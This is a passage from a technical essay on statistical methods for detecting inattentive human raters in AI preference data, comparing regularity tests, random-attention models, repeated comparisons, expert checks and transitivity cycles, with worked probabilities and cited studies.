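Suppose 27% choose A from the pair and 35% choose it from the three. Then at least 8% would pick A from the three but B from the pair, because otherwise A's share could not have grown by 8 points. Those people would commit counterfactual violations, but the data don't show who they are. The true figure could be higher, because people who would switch in the opposite direction offset some of the increase. For the same reason, a share that stays level or falls doesn't prove that nobody would violate WARP.

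The assignment has to be random. If a vendor gives the three-way choices to its most experienced raters, the groups may differ in taste before anyone adds a response. The groups also have to be large. At the conventional 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing 27% from 35% requires about 520 raters in each group for a single prompt, so ten raters per prompt is far too few. Regularity also limits the average change across prompts, so a developer could pool many prompts by naming in advance the response expected to gain in each.

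Many inattentive raters satisfy regularity. Guessers choose A half the time from a pair and a third of the time from three, as would a population of careful people divided equally among the six possible rankings. Someone who reads only the openings and picks the best one also satisfies it, because they have a fixed ranking of the openings. So does a mix of guessers, skimmers and careful raters. The test can detect inattention only when the added response changes which of the other responses people notice. A violation can also occur without inattention, since preferences can shift with the available options.

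### Models in which attention is random

Random-attention models describe how such a change in noticing might work by giving each possible consideration set a probability. What a person notices in the same choice set can therefore vary by chance, whereas in Lim's model it changes only after the person has picked an overlooked response from another set. In the simplest random-attention model, a person notices each response with a fixed probability, whatever else is on the screen. Adding C then cannot make A more likely to be chosen, so this model also satisfies regularity.

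Logit attention, a more flexible model, gives every possible consideration set a weight. The probability of considering a particular set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets available. Suppose everyone prefers B to A and A to C, with these weights:

| Responses considered | Weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A |
| B | 1 | B |
| A and B | 2 | B |
| A and C | 1 | A |
| A, B and C | 1 | B |

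The remaining sets, C alone and B with C, have almost no weight. When only A and B are on the screen, the weights add up to 4 and A wins 1 time in 4. With C added, the weights add up to 6 and A wins 2 times in 6, so its share rises from 25% to 33% although nobody's preferences have changed. C might have this effect if, like A, it spares the friend's feelings, so that people who notice C compare it with A and never consider B.

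Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, avoid choosing a formula for attention. They assume only that removing a response outside a consideration set T never makes T less likely. If μ(T | S) is the probability that someone facing S considers exactly T, then

$$\mu(T \mid S) \;\le\; \mu(T \mid S \setminus \{z\}) \quad \text{whenever } z \notin T$$

They call this monotonic attention. Attention filters and logit attention both satisfy it. In the example above, the chance of considering only A is 1 in 4 without C and 1 in 6 with C.

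Under this assumption, a rise in A's share when C is added shows that some people prefer A to C. Adding C doesn't make consideration sets that leave it out any more likely, so those sets can't account for the rise. Some of A's extra choices must come from people who considered both A and C and picked A. As with a single rater whose choice changes when C is removed, the developer learns how A compares with C but not how A compares with B.

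Monotonic attention puts no limits on choices from pairs alone, because it allows a person facing A and B to consider only A with any frequency. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore add a further restriction for binary choices. They intend their model mainly for one decision maker whose choices are observed many times, such as a regular shopper at a grocery store. It also works for a group whose members have the same preferences and differ only in what they notice. Raters might meet that condition when one response is plainly wrong, but in those cases a developer could use a golden question instead.

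*A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) combines monotonic attention with preferences that differ across people. The model requires the mix of preferences in the population to stay the same across choice sets, which randomly assigning raters to choice sets would ensure, apart from chance differences. It doesn't require data from every possible choice set, which helps a developer who can test only a few.

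### An experiment with lotteries

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tested several of these models in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, using 12,297 choices made by 2,135 Mechanical Turk workers. The experiment used five lotteries, and together the participants faced all 31 possible combinations of one to five. Every choice set also included a sure payment of 12 tokens, which participants received if they skipped the task.

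The researchers also varied how hard the lotteries were to understand. At the hardest level, participants had to do a long sum to work out each prize. At the middle level the sums were shorter, and at the easiest level participants could read the prizes directly. Everyone chose from the same set of lotteries at all three levels, starting with the hardest.

To limit learning, the researchers gave each person either the full set of five lotteries or two sets with no lottery in common. This protected the comparison between groups, but it also meant that no one's choices could violate WARP across sets. The experiment could reject a theory about the population without identifying any inattentive person.

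The researchers pooled all the choices and rejected the theory that people consider every option and differ only in their fixed preferences (p = 0.0037), but they could not reject logit attention (p = 0.26). The rejection may look stronger than it is, because the test treats the choices as independent although each participant made three or six. The published version, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2023), reaches the same conclusion.

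Violations of regularity were hard to find even here. At the medium cost, adding a lottery raised another lottery's share in about 15 of 140 comparisons. The average rise was between one and five percentage points, depending on which lottery the researchers added, and some of those rises were probably due to chance. Separate tests at each cost found weak evidence against full attention at the medium cost (p = 0.09) and none at the high and low costs.

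Varying the effort gave clearer results. Participants took the sure payment about 16 percentage points more often with the longest sums than with the shortest, although the lotteries were the same. Full attention could explain the choices at all three lengths only if people's preferences changed with the length of the sums (p < 0.002 for full attention with stable preferences). Logit attention could explain them with one stable mix of preferences (p = 0.66). The fixed order is a weakness because participants had already seen the lotteries twice when they reached the shortest sums, and experience may account for part of the change.

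The researchers used logit attention and an assumption about attitudes to risk to estimate how many people offered all five lotteries failed to pick their favorite. The estimates were 24% at the high cost, 17% at the medium cost and 4% at the low cost. They depend on the assumption that anyone who chose the sure payment considered none of the lotteries, but a very cautious person might choose it on purpose. At one level of risk aversion in the researchers' calculations, the sure payment of 12 tokens is better than four of the five lotteries.

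A rater choosing between two buttons has no such default, so a developer would have to add one to estimate attention this way. The most obvious option is a skip button, but raters who have read both responses and have no preference would press it too.

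## Asking a rater the same comparison twice

The easiest overlap for a developer to add is an exact repeat, in which the same rater sees the same prompt and two responses again. It requires no third response or second group of raters. Liu and colleagues propose using such repeats to estimate how often a rater pays attention, a method they call self-consistency monitoring.

### Counting matches

Suppose a rater has 2,000 comparisons to judge. The developer picks 100 of them at random and adds a second copy of each to her queue without telling her which ones. Her test-retest agreement is the share of those 100 that she answers the same way both times.

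To get from this share to her attention, the developer needs a model of where matches come from. In Liu and colleagues' model, she judges a share η of comparisons with care, which is her attention rate, and flips a coin on the rest. When she flips a coin, her two labels match half the time. When she is careful, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is her instability. One way to picture δ is that on this share of her careful comparisons her second answer is effectively random, and half of those random answers match anyway. Putting the two cases together gives

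$$P(\text{match}) = (1-\eta)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

A rater who always guesses will match their own first choice 50% of the time, and one who is always careful and steady will match it 100% of the time. If δ is zero, the developer can calculate the attention rate η by subtracting 50% from the agreement rate and doubling the result. For example, 90% agreement gives an η of 0.8.

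### Two unknowns and one number

The formula contains η and δ only as the product η(1 − δ), so the agreement rate can't separate them, however many comparisons the developer repeats. All three of these raters would match on about 90 of 100 repeats:

| Rater | What happens on 100 repeats |
|---|---|
| η = 0.8, δ = 0 | She guesses on 20 and matches on 10 of those by luck. She matches on all of the other 80. |
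| η = 1, δ = 0.2 | She reads all 100 with care, but has no settled answer on 20 and matches on 10 of those. |
| η = 0.89, with separate lapses | She is careful both times on 80. On the other 20 she guesses at least once, and she matches on 10 of those. |

The last row drops an assumption in the formula. Liu and colleagues treat a comparison as careful or careless as a whole, so a rater who read it properly the first time does so again. This suits someone who skips anything long or technical, because she will skip the same comparisons when they return. It doesn't suit someone who gets tired in the afternoon. If her lapses are independent on the two occasions and she has a firm preference whenever she reads, she matches for certain when she is careful both times, which has probability η², and half the time otherwise:

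$$P(\text{match}) = \eta^2 + \frac{1-\eta^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}$$

Setting this to 0.9 gives η² = 0.8 and η ≈ 0.89. So the same 90% could mean that a rater guesses on 20% of her labels, 11% or none.

The developer ought to treat these raters differently. A warning might help the two who guess, but it would be unfair to the one who reads everything. Throwing out the comparisons on which a rater contradicted herself removes 10 of the 20 that the rater in the top row guessed on, but it also removes 10 that the rater in the middle row read carefully.

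Instability can look like extreme carelessness. A person who reads both wedding responses every time but has a 73% chance of choosing the honest one will give the same answer on only 61% of repeats. If the developer assumed that δ was zero, they would conclude that she guesses on almost four comparisons in five.

### A test with 100 repeats

Liu and colleagues frame the decision as a test between two levels of attention. In their example, the target attention rate is 95%, and raters at 80% or below face a penalty. If δ is zero, the expected agreement is 97.5% for a rater at 95% attention and 90% for a rater at 80%. Suppose the developer repeats 100 comparisons and passes anyone with at least 95 matches. Under the binomial distribution, about 96% of raters at the target would pass, compared with about 6% of raters at 80%, so 100 repeated labels are enough for a good test.

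This depends heavily on δ being zero. If δ is 0.1, a rater at the target has an expected agreement of 92.75% and fails 74% of the time. A rater who judges every comparison carefully but has a δ of 0.2 fails 94% of the time, as often as a steady rater who guesses on a fifth of her work. Even a developer who knew that δ was 0.1 and lowered the cutoff to 91 matches would fail 19% of raters at the target and pass 9% of those at the penalty level.

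Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items after at least 20 others, preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% gives 100 repeats per rater and adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also say that a reliable estimate needs at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which seems optimistic. If a rater matches on 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for η(1 − δ) is about 0.40 to 0.94. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who guesses nearly all the time, but not to distinguish an attention rate of 0.8 from one of 0.95.

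Some researchers rely on samples of this size. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) asked ten people which actions they would want a robot to take in 1,800 scenarios. It repeated 20 scenarios for each person without marking them as repeats, and gave more weight in the benchmark's overall score to people who agreed with themselves more often. With so few repeats, some of the difference in weights is probably due to luck.

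### Checking against an expert

The more usual method is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons and count how often the rater agrees. Liu and colleagues show that this agreement has the same form as before, with a different multiplier:

$$P(\text{match with expert}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,\bar c}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here p is the probability that a careful rater picks the first response, p_e is the probability that the expert does, and c̄ is the average of c over the comparisons. When both probabilities are 0.73, c is 0.21. A fully careful rater then matches the expert 61% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time, so agreement with the expert separates them by only 11 percentage points.

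The researchers also estimated how many labels would need checking even if p were known perfectly, using preference models' predictions in place of p. On three datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), it took between 100 and 500 labels per rater to reduce the combined risk of passing a bad rater and failing a good one to a reasonable level. Most comparisons in those datasets are close calls, on which careful labels look much like random ones. Far fewer labels were enough on Skywork, where most comparisons have a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the developer assesses her weekly, an expert would have to recheck a few hundred of them each time. The researchers point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labeling.

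Their analysis finds that repetition does better than expert checks when 1 − δ is at least as large as c̄. They prove that the error in estimating η can't shrink faster than 1/(c̄√n) with n expert checks, or faster than 1/((1 − δ)√n) with n repeats. With δ at 0.2 and c̄ at 0.21, expert checking would need about 14 times as many comparisons as repetition to reach the same bound.

That advantage exists only if people agree with themselves more than they agree with others. Suppose anyone who reads the wedding responses has a 73% chance of choosing the honest one each time. Then 1 − δ is 0.21, the same as c, and the developer learns no more from a rater's own second label than from an expert's label. Liu and colleagues consider it natural for a careful rater to be consistent, and they compare the two methods using several assumed values of δ. Measuring δ requires data from people who judged the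 same thing twice.

### Why the limited-attention model forbids a reversal

In Lim's model, a rater never changes her answer just because the same pair, {A, B}, comes back. Other comparisons in between make no difference if neither A nor B appears in them. By the Past Dependence axiom, each of these comparisons could change her next choice from {A, B} only to the response she has just picked, which isn't in the pair. Lim doesn't discuss raters, but most preference data meets this condition, because a response normally appears in only one comparison.

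Lim's model rules out the contradiction that developers can look for most easily, in which a rater sees the same comparison twice and chooses differently. A rater who picks A on Monday and B on Thursday has shown noise or a change of judgment, not the limited attention that Lim describes. She may still have been inattentive in a way that the model excludes, for example by reading to the last paragraph on Thursday but not on Monday. The model also gives no reason to trust Thursday's label over Monday's, since no choice from another set drew her attention to B in between.

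Conversely, a rater who looks only at the flashier response will make the same choice on every repeat, so the formula will give her an attention rate of 1.

### Repeated judgments of AI responses

The most direct measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Ten participants returned after three days and judged a total of 75 pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 51 pairs (68%), including 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one response "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%). The researchers considered this too inconsistent and tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments.

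In the formula, 68% agreement gives η(1 − δ) = 0.36. If the participants' careful judgments were perfectly steady, they must have guessed on almost two thirds of the pairs. That seems unlikely for people reading answers to their own questions, so instability probably accounts for much of the disagreement. The pairs weren't especially similar either, since the researchers had an AI model screen 100 pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the largest relevant differences. However, 0.36 is probably somewhat low, because participants could also answer "about the same", and anyone who moved to that answer counted as inconsistent. Someone pressing one of the five buttons at random would match only 40% of the time, instead of the 50% that the formula assumes.

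The gap between strong and slight preferences fits the idea that people waver most on close calls. Steady preferences and a constant rate of guessing would not produce it, unless guessers tend to mark their preferences as slight. But with so few judgments, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

If all ten participants were fully attentive, then 1 − δ was 0.36. Where c̄ is 0.21, using an expert would still take about 3 times as many comparisons as repetition, rather than 14 times as many.

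*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers some evidence that attentive raters give inconsistent answers. Its raters scored how similar two AI responses were in form, in meaning and overall, then scored some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in the opposite order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. The same raters gave pairs of identical responses the top score 46 times out of 48. So raters who almost always got the obvious cases right still changed between a fifth and a third of their scores on the repeated pairs. Repeating an exact score is harder than picking the same winner twice, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of δ for preference labels.

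### The repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues had no planned repeats, so they searched PRISM for accidental ones. They found 683 pairs of similar exchanges in which the same person had scored both. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

Many of those 136 pairs weren't true repeats, so this isn't a rate of test-retest disagreement. The prompts were identical in 135 pairs, but the responses were also identical in only 65 of them. In the other 70, the rater was scoring a different text and may have had good reason to score it differently. The researchers then kept only pairs whose responses also came from the same model, which left 44. The scores in those pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35.

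The 44 cases can't be used to calculate an agreement rate either. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so every case is a disagreement. They acknowledge that they can't estimate from these cases how common any kind of inconsistency is.

What they could do was ask why each disagreement arose. They coded every case for the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for judging it conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. Then they sorted the cases by interpretation:

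| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Task confusion or careless reading | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

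All 18 disagreements about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, which the researchers take as some support for their categories. The support is weak because they had already treated such content as a sign of a non-attitude. Inattention also fits many of these cases, since a person who drags a slider without reading would give a greeting 10 on one occasion and 100 on another. One rater gave an accurate explanation of the rules on burying a geocache 89 points and then 15, which looks at least as much like a lapse in attention as a lack of opinion.

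Context could explain other inconsistencies. PRISM's participants scored turns within whole conversations, so the same polite reply to a thank-you may have followed good advice in one conversation and bad advice in another.

In response to the objection about inattention, Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that these inconsistencies vary with wording and content. That is a fair argument against blaming every inconsistency on carelessness. It is weaker for these 44 cases, because 26 of them concerned social pleasantries or questions of fact, which a careful reader should seldom find difficult.

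### Repeated labels in other language tasks

Researchers who collect labels on text seldom check whether people give the same label when they see the same item again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported such a check. More than half of those were about machine translation.

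They then ran a test of their own, in which 16 crowdworkers labeled the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The workers gave the same label 74% of the time overall:

| Task | Possible labels | Same label both times | Excess over guessing, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 0.49 |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% | 0.54 |
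| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 72.6% | 0.59 |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 0.61 |

The last column corresponds to η(1 − δ), assuming a guesser picks each label equally often. The top two tasks switch order in this column because someone guessing among three labels matches only a third of the time. These figures probably understate agreement on ordinary text, since the researchers chose items on which earlier labelers had disagreed.

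The workers differed little in consistency. The least consistent gave the same answer both times on 67.5% of items and the most consistent on 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across workers. With 200 items each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. If a few careless workers had caused the inconsistency, the spread would have been much wider. Difficult items are a more natural explanation, although Abercrombie and colleagues allow that inattention may have contributed. The workers could also all have been careless to a similar degree.

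They had hoped to use these numbers to tell why workers disagreed. They reasoned that an item is a matter of opinion if workers disagree with each other but not with themselves, and that it is ambiguous or poorly labeled if workers also disagree with themselves. To check this, they asked two researchers to mark the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two researchers often disagreed, and their final classifications had no detectable relationship to how consistent the workers had been (p = 0.26).

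Even an expert can label the same material inconsistently. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story. The expert, who had devised the labels, did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries stayed fairly stable, but agreement between the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is one person on an unusually interpretive task, but it is hard to attribute such low agreement to the expert not reading the text.

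The direction in which a rater's answers change can help separate a shifting standard from noise. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two people each labeled a set of examples that included 80 hidden repeats. One kept 61 of the 80 labels and the other kept 67. The first person changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, about as even a split as random slips would produce. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, and also used that label more often in a batch done on a later day. Two changes are too few to prove that the second person's standard shifted, but with more repeats a developer could look for the same pattern in preference labels. For example, if nearly all of a rater's reversals are toward the shorter response, the rater's standard has probably shifted.

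The interval between the two judgments also affects agreement, as two experiments cited by Abercrombie and colleagues found. Li and colleagues (2010) repeated a task of matching words across translations after one week, two weeks and a month, and consistency fell steadily. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found the same for ratings repeated after intervals ranging from a few minutes to a few days. People may remember their earlier answers at first, or their judgments may drift later on. Either way, δ depends on when the developer asks again. If one developer repeats comparisons after an hour and another after a month, they could get different estimates of η from the same rater, even if she was equally careful for both.

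## Overlapping comparisons, cycles and corrected choices

Repeating a comparison uses up a label and adds little new information about the responses. A developer can also check a rater's consistency without repeats by having her judge every pair among three responses to one prompt. In the wedding example, she would compare A (the white lie) with C (the expensive gift), then B (the honest advice) with C, then A with B. If she picks A, then C, then B, her answers form a cycle, and no ranking of the three responses fits them.

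### How errors turn into cycles

Suppose the rater does have a ranking, but on each comparison she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, independently of the others. Three comparisons have eight possible patterns of answers. Six of them match a ranking and two are cycles. One cycle appears when she gets only the comparison between her best and worst responses wrong, and the other when she gets that comparison right and both others wrong. Together,

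$$P(\text{cycle}) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

For a guesser, the error rate ε is 1/2, and a set of three comparisons, or triad, forms a cycle with probability 1/4. A repeated pair produces a contradiction when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε), or 1/2 for a guesser. A triad is therefore half as likely as a repeated pair to expose an error, and it takes three labels instead of two.

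Triads are less sensitive because many errors don't create a cycle. If a rater ranks the responses B, A, C and mistakenly picks A over B, her three answers still fit the ranking A, B, C. A single error creates a cycle only if it reverses her choice between the responses she ranks first and last.

### Twenty triads or thirty repeats

With 60 labels to spend on checking a rater, a developer could buy 20 triads or 30 repeated pairs. Suppose the developer flags anyone with at least three cycles in the triads, or at least six contradictions in the repeats. These cutoffs flag a nearly careful rater about equally often. If raters guess on some comparisons, at random, and answer the rest correctly, the results are:

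| Rater | Error rate ε | Flagged by 20 triads | Flagged by 30 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on 10% of comparisons | 0.05 | 7% | 6% |
| Guesses on 40% | 0.2 | 64% | 95% |
| Guesses on all | 0.5 | 91% | Over 99% |

Both tests catch most people who guess all the time, but repeats are much better at catching someone who guesses on 40% of her work.

The gap narrows when careful raters choose inconsistently between responses of similar quality. Suppose a rater reads everything, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three responses. She picks the better of two neighbors 73% of the time and prefers the best to the worst 88% of the time. She contradicts herself on 33% of repeated pairs, two thirds of a guesser's rate, but only 13% of her triads are cycles, about half of a guesser's rate. Her errors fall mostly on neighboring responses, where a single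 error can't cause a cycle. Thirty repeats still separate her from a guesser somewhat better than 20 triads do, but by much less than the table suggests.

Triads also leave the developer with more data for training a reward model, because 60 labels cover 60 different pairs in triads but only 30 if each pair is labeled twice. Using more responses per prompt produces more triads from the same number of labels. Six responses to one prompt make 15 pairs and 20 triads, so 60 labels on four such prompts give 80 triads. These overlap, and one error can cause up to four cycles, so they provide less evidence than 80 separate triads. But a guesser should produce about 20 cycles in them, compared with 5 in the 20 separate triads that 60 labels would otherwise cover.

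### A test with three rounds

Lim's model of limited attention allows a rater to make choices that form a cycle, but strictly limits what she can do next. Lim does not propose the test described here, which applies the model to raters.

Each response in a cycle wins exactly once, so by the end she has chosen all three. In the model, she keeps paying attention to any response she has chosen before, so she then considers both responses in every comparison and picks the better one. If the developer shows her the same three pairs again, her answers must fit a ranking, and in a third round she must repeat her second-round answers exactly.

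Her second round must also keep the last verdict of the first. Suppose she picks A over C, then C over B, then B over A. When she picked B over A, she had already chosen A once, so she considered it and still preferred B. That leaves three possible rankings: B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, B, A. A guesser has 3 chances in 8 of producing one of them in the second round, and 1 chance in 8 of repeating it in the third. The probability of passing both is

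$$\frac{3}{8}\times\frac{1}{8} = \frac{3}{64} \approx 5\%$$

The model is even more restrictive if the cycle runs the other way, so that she picks C over A, then B over C, then A over B. Her second and third choices each reject the option she had just chosen, so under the model both must be true preferences, and her ranking must be A, B, C. A guesser then passes with probability 1/64 if the developer enforces everything the model implies.

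A rater who overlooked B when it appeared beside C may switch from C to B in the second round, but switching back to C in the third (a flip-flop) is a violation. Lim expects violations to vanish as a person's history grows, but violations caused by guessing will continue at the same rate in every round. Looking only for flip-flops within each pair is a weaker check, because a guesser avoids them on all three pairs 42% of the time ((3/4)³). Most of the test's power to detect guessing comes from requiring second-round answers to fit a ranking and third-round answers to match those from the second.

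### When a careful rater slips

In the model, every choice reveals the best response the person considered, so a misplaced click counts as a real preference.

Consider two raters who give the same answers in the first round. One ranks the responses B, A, C but overlooked B when it appeared beside C. The other ranks them A, C, B, because she thinks sparing the friend's feelings matters most. She reads everything, but clicks the wrong button on the last comparison. If neither makes another mistake, their answers are:

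| Comparison | First round, both raters | Later rounds, rater who overlooked B | Later rounds, rater who slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | A | A |
| B and C | C | B | C |
| A and B | B | B | A |

The inattentive rater passes and the attentive one fails. The model treats the attentive rater's slip as proof that she prefers B to A, so her return to A violates Weak Stability, the axiom that forbids switching back and forth. To pass, she would have to repeat her mistake in both later rounds and make at least one other mistake each time, so that her answers fit a ranking. If she errs on 5% of comparisons, the chance of this is about 1 in 90,000, whereas a rater who guesses passes about 1 time in 21.

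If the developer shuffles the order of the pairs, the slip that causes a cycle comes last only about a third of the time. When it comes earlier, the rater can correct it without reversing the last verdict. A careful rater who errs on 5% of comparisons passes about 48% of the time after a cycle, compared with 5% for a guesser. The careful rater also produces far fewer cycles. The test therefore provides some evidence about guessing, but a developer who treated one failure as proof of carelessness would wrongly flag many careful raters.

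### Adding an error rate

A version that allows for errors would have to keep the axioms as a description of what the rater intends and let her clicks differ from those intentions at some rate. Lim warns that without Weak Stability, a person's choices could "go wild" and would no longer reveal any preferences, so dropping the axioms would not solve the problem.

Allowing for even a simple error rate changes the verdict on the attentive rater. With ε at 0.05, her nine answers contain one error and eight correct choices, so their probability is 0.05 × 0.95⁸, or 0.033. A guesser would give the same answers with probability (1/2)⁹, or 0.002. The attentive rater is therefore about 17 times as likely as a guesser to give these answers, which the strict model rules out.

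But the inattentive rater's answers get the same probabilities, because an error rate alone doesn't distinguish her oversight from a random slip. To tell oversights from slips, the developer has to see which verdicts are reversed across many cycles. In Lim's model, an oversight can't affect the last comparison of a cycle, so later rounds never reverse that verdict. They would reverse it about a third of the time if the rater made random slips, and half the time if she guessed. If a developer followed up 30 cycles, the last verdict would therefore never be reversed under Lim's model, but would be reversed about ten times if the cycles came from occasional slips.

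The developer can also use the later rounds to estimate ε. In the model, the answers a rater intends to give don't change between the second and third rounds, so any change in her recorded answers must come from error. If ε is 0.05, about 9.5% of recorded answers should change between those rounds. A higher rate of change between the first and second rounds would suggest that she is correcting oversights. For this comparison, the developer should run all three rounds on randomly chosen triads, whether or not the first answers form a cycle. Cycles contain a disproportionate share of errors, so following up only on cycles would make the first round look less accurate than it was.

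A fuller version would let ε be larger on close comparisons. It would also include a probability that a rater considers her past choices, instead of assuming she always does, since she may have forgotten a response she chose an hour ago. Estimating these quantities for each rater would take many triads.

Economists have built parts of such a model. Wei treats attention as random and derives limits on how often a person should choose each option, instead of forbidding particular choices. The model also allows what people consider to depend on what they prefer, but it relies on decision times, which a developer would have to record. Rochanahastin tested two theories of limited attention in an experiment, comparing how often people violated each theory's axioms with how often random choices would. By that standard, the attention-filter theory of Masatlioglu and colleagues was the more plausible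 of the two. A developer could use the same benchmark to check whether a rater violates the axioms less often than someone guessing would, without assuming that careful raters never violate them.

### How often cycles occur

No study appears to have reported how often individual human raters produce cycles when they compare AI responses, but the repeat tests allow a rough prediction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed their answers on 32% of repeated pairs. If every comparison has the same error rate, the cycle rate should be half that, or 16%. If errors cluster on close calls, as in the Bradley–Terry example, it should be nearer 12%. Both figures may be too high, since the 32% includes moves to "about the same". Careful raters therefore probably produce some cycles, perhaps half as many as a guesser.

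The published cycle rates are for AI judges. Jahan and colleagues had three models, all now outdated, compare long answers to questions, and found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's triads, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues found rates of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a larger one.

These rates aren't a good guide to human raters. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it can have a consistent bias that produces cycles without any lapse of attention. Jahan and colleagues also ask a model for each judgment three times and take the majority, which removes some of the randomness that a single human label would have.

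The meaning of a cycle rate also depends on which triads researchers count. If B beats both A and C, or loses to both, the answers fit a ranking whichever of A and C the rater prefers. Jahan and colleagues call such triads untestable. A rater who guesses produces cycles in 25% of all triads, but in 50% of testable ones. A cycle rate of 15% is therefore much more reassuring if untestable triads were excluded.

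Tripathi and colleagues also had their AI judges rank three responses at a time, to see whether replacing one reversed the order of the other two. When the replaced response was listed last, this happened 10.5% of the time with the smaller model and 7.1% with the larger. When it was listed first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. Detecting these reversals also requires overlapping sets, and the difference between positions suggests that the layout of the list contributed to them.

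### Screening crowd workers

Researchers studying audio and video quality used this idea on crowd workers well before RLHF became common. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2009) wanted to move their listening and viewing tests from the laboratory to the internet, where nobody would supervise the participants. They warned that even paid participants might answer carelessly or dishonestly, so they had participants compare two clips at a time so that they could check the answers against each other.

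*Quadrant of Euphoria*, which describes a platform for such tests, calls this check the Transitivity Satisfaction Rate. The rate is high when few of a participant's triads are cycles. The platform also replaced category ratings, such as "good" or "fair", with paired comparisons. Ratings can't be screened this way, because pairs derived from them can't contain a cycle. A later paper, *Crowdsourcing Multimedia QoE Evaluation*, lists "cheat detection" as an advantage of the method.

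The check needs a participant to judge every pair in a group, and it works much better with larger groups. The chance that a guesser produces no cycles at all falls quickly:

| Items in the group | Comparisons | Chance that a guesser has no cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 2% |

A rater who guesses produces triads without cycles 75% of the time on average, so a rate of 80% is only slightly better than guessing.

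The method seems better suited to clips than to AI responses. If researchers compress one song to several levels, most listeners should agree on a rough order, and a careful listener has little reason to produce a cycle. Responses to the wedding prompt differ in honesty, kindness and practicality, and a careful rater can weigh these in a way that produces cycles. For example, she might pick the kinder of two responses when they are about equally honest, but the more honest one when the gap in honesty is large. Suppose the second of three responses is slightly less honest but kinder than the first, the third is slightly less honest but kinder than the second, and the gap in honesty between the first and third is large. She will prefer the second to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third. She would give the same answers if asked again, so she would pass every repeat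 test but fail the cycle test. A guesser who produced a cycle would repeat it in both later rounds only 1 time in 64, so a cycle that keeps coming back is more likely to reflect a rule than inattention.

Screening for cycles, like repeat tests, misses raters who always follow a simple rule, such as picking the louder clip or the longer response.

### Cycles in pooled labels

When the labels in a triad come from different people, a cycle is even weaker evidence of carelessness. Careful raters may disagree, and collecting more labels does not always remove the cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of the population ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then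 prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

Suppose a developer draws a different person from this population for each comparison. The three labels form a cycle with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3+\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

These careful people would produce cycles more often than a group of guessers, whose rate is 1/4. A developer who used pooled cycles to measure carelessness would rate them as worse than random. If each person judged all three pairs instead, the careful people would produce no cycles, while a quarter of the guessers' triads would still be cyclic.

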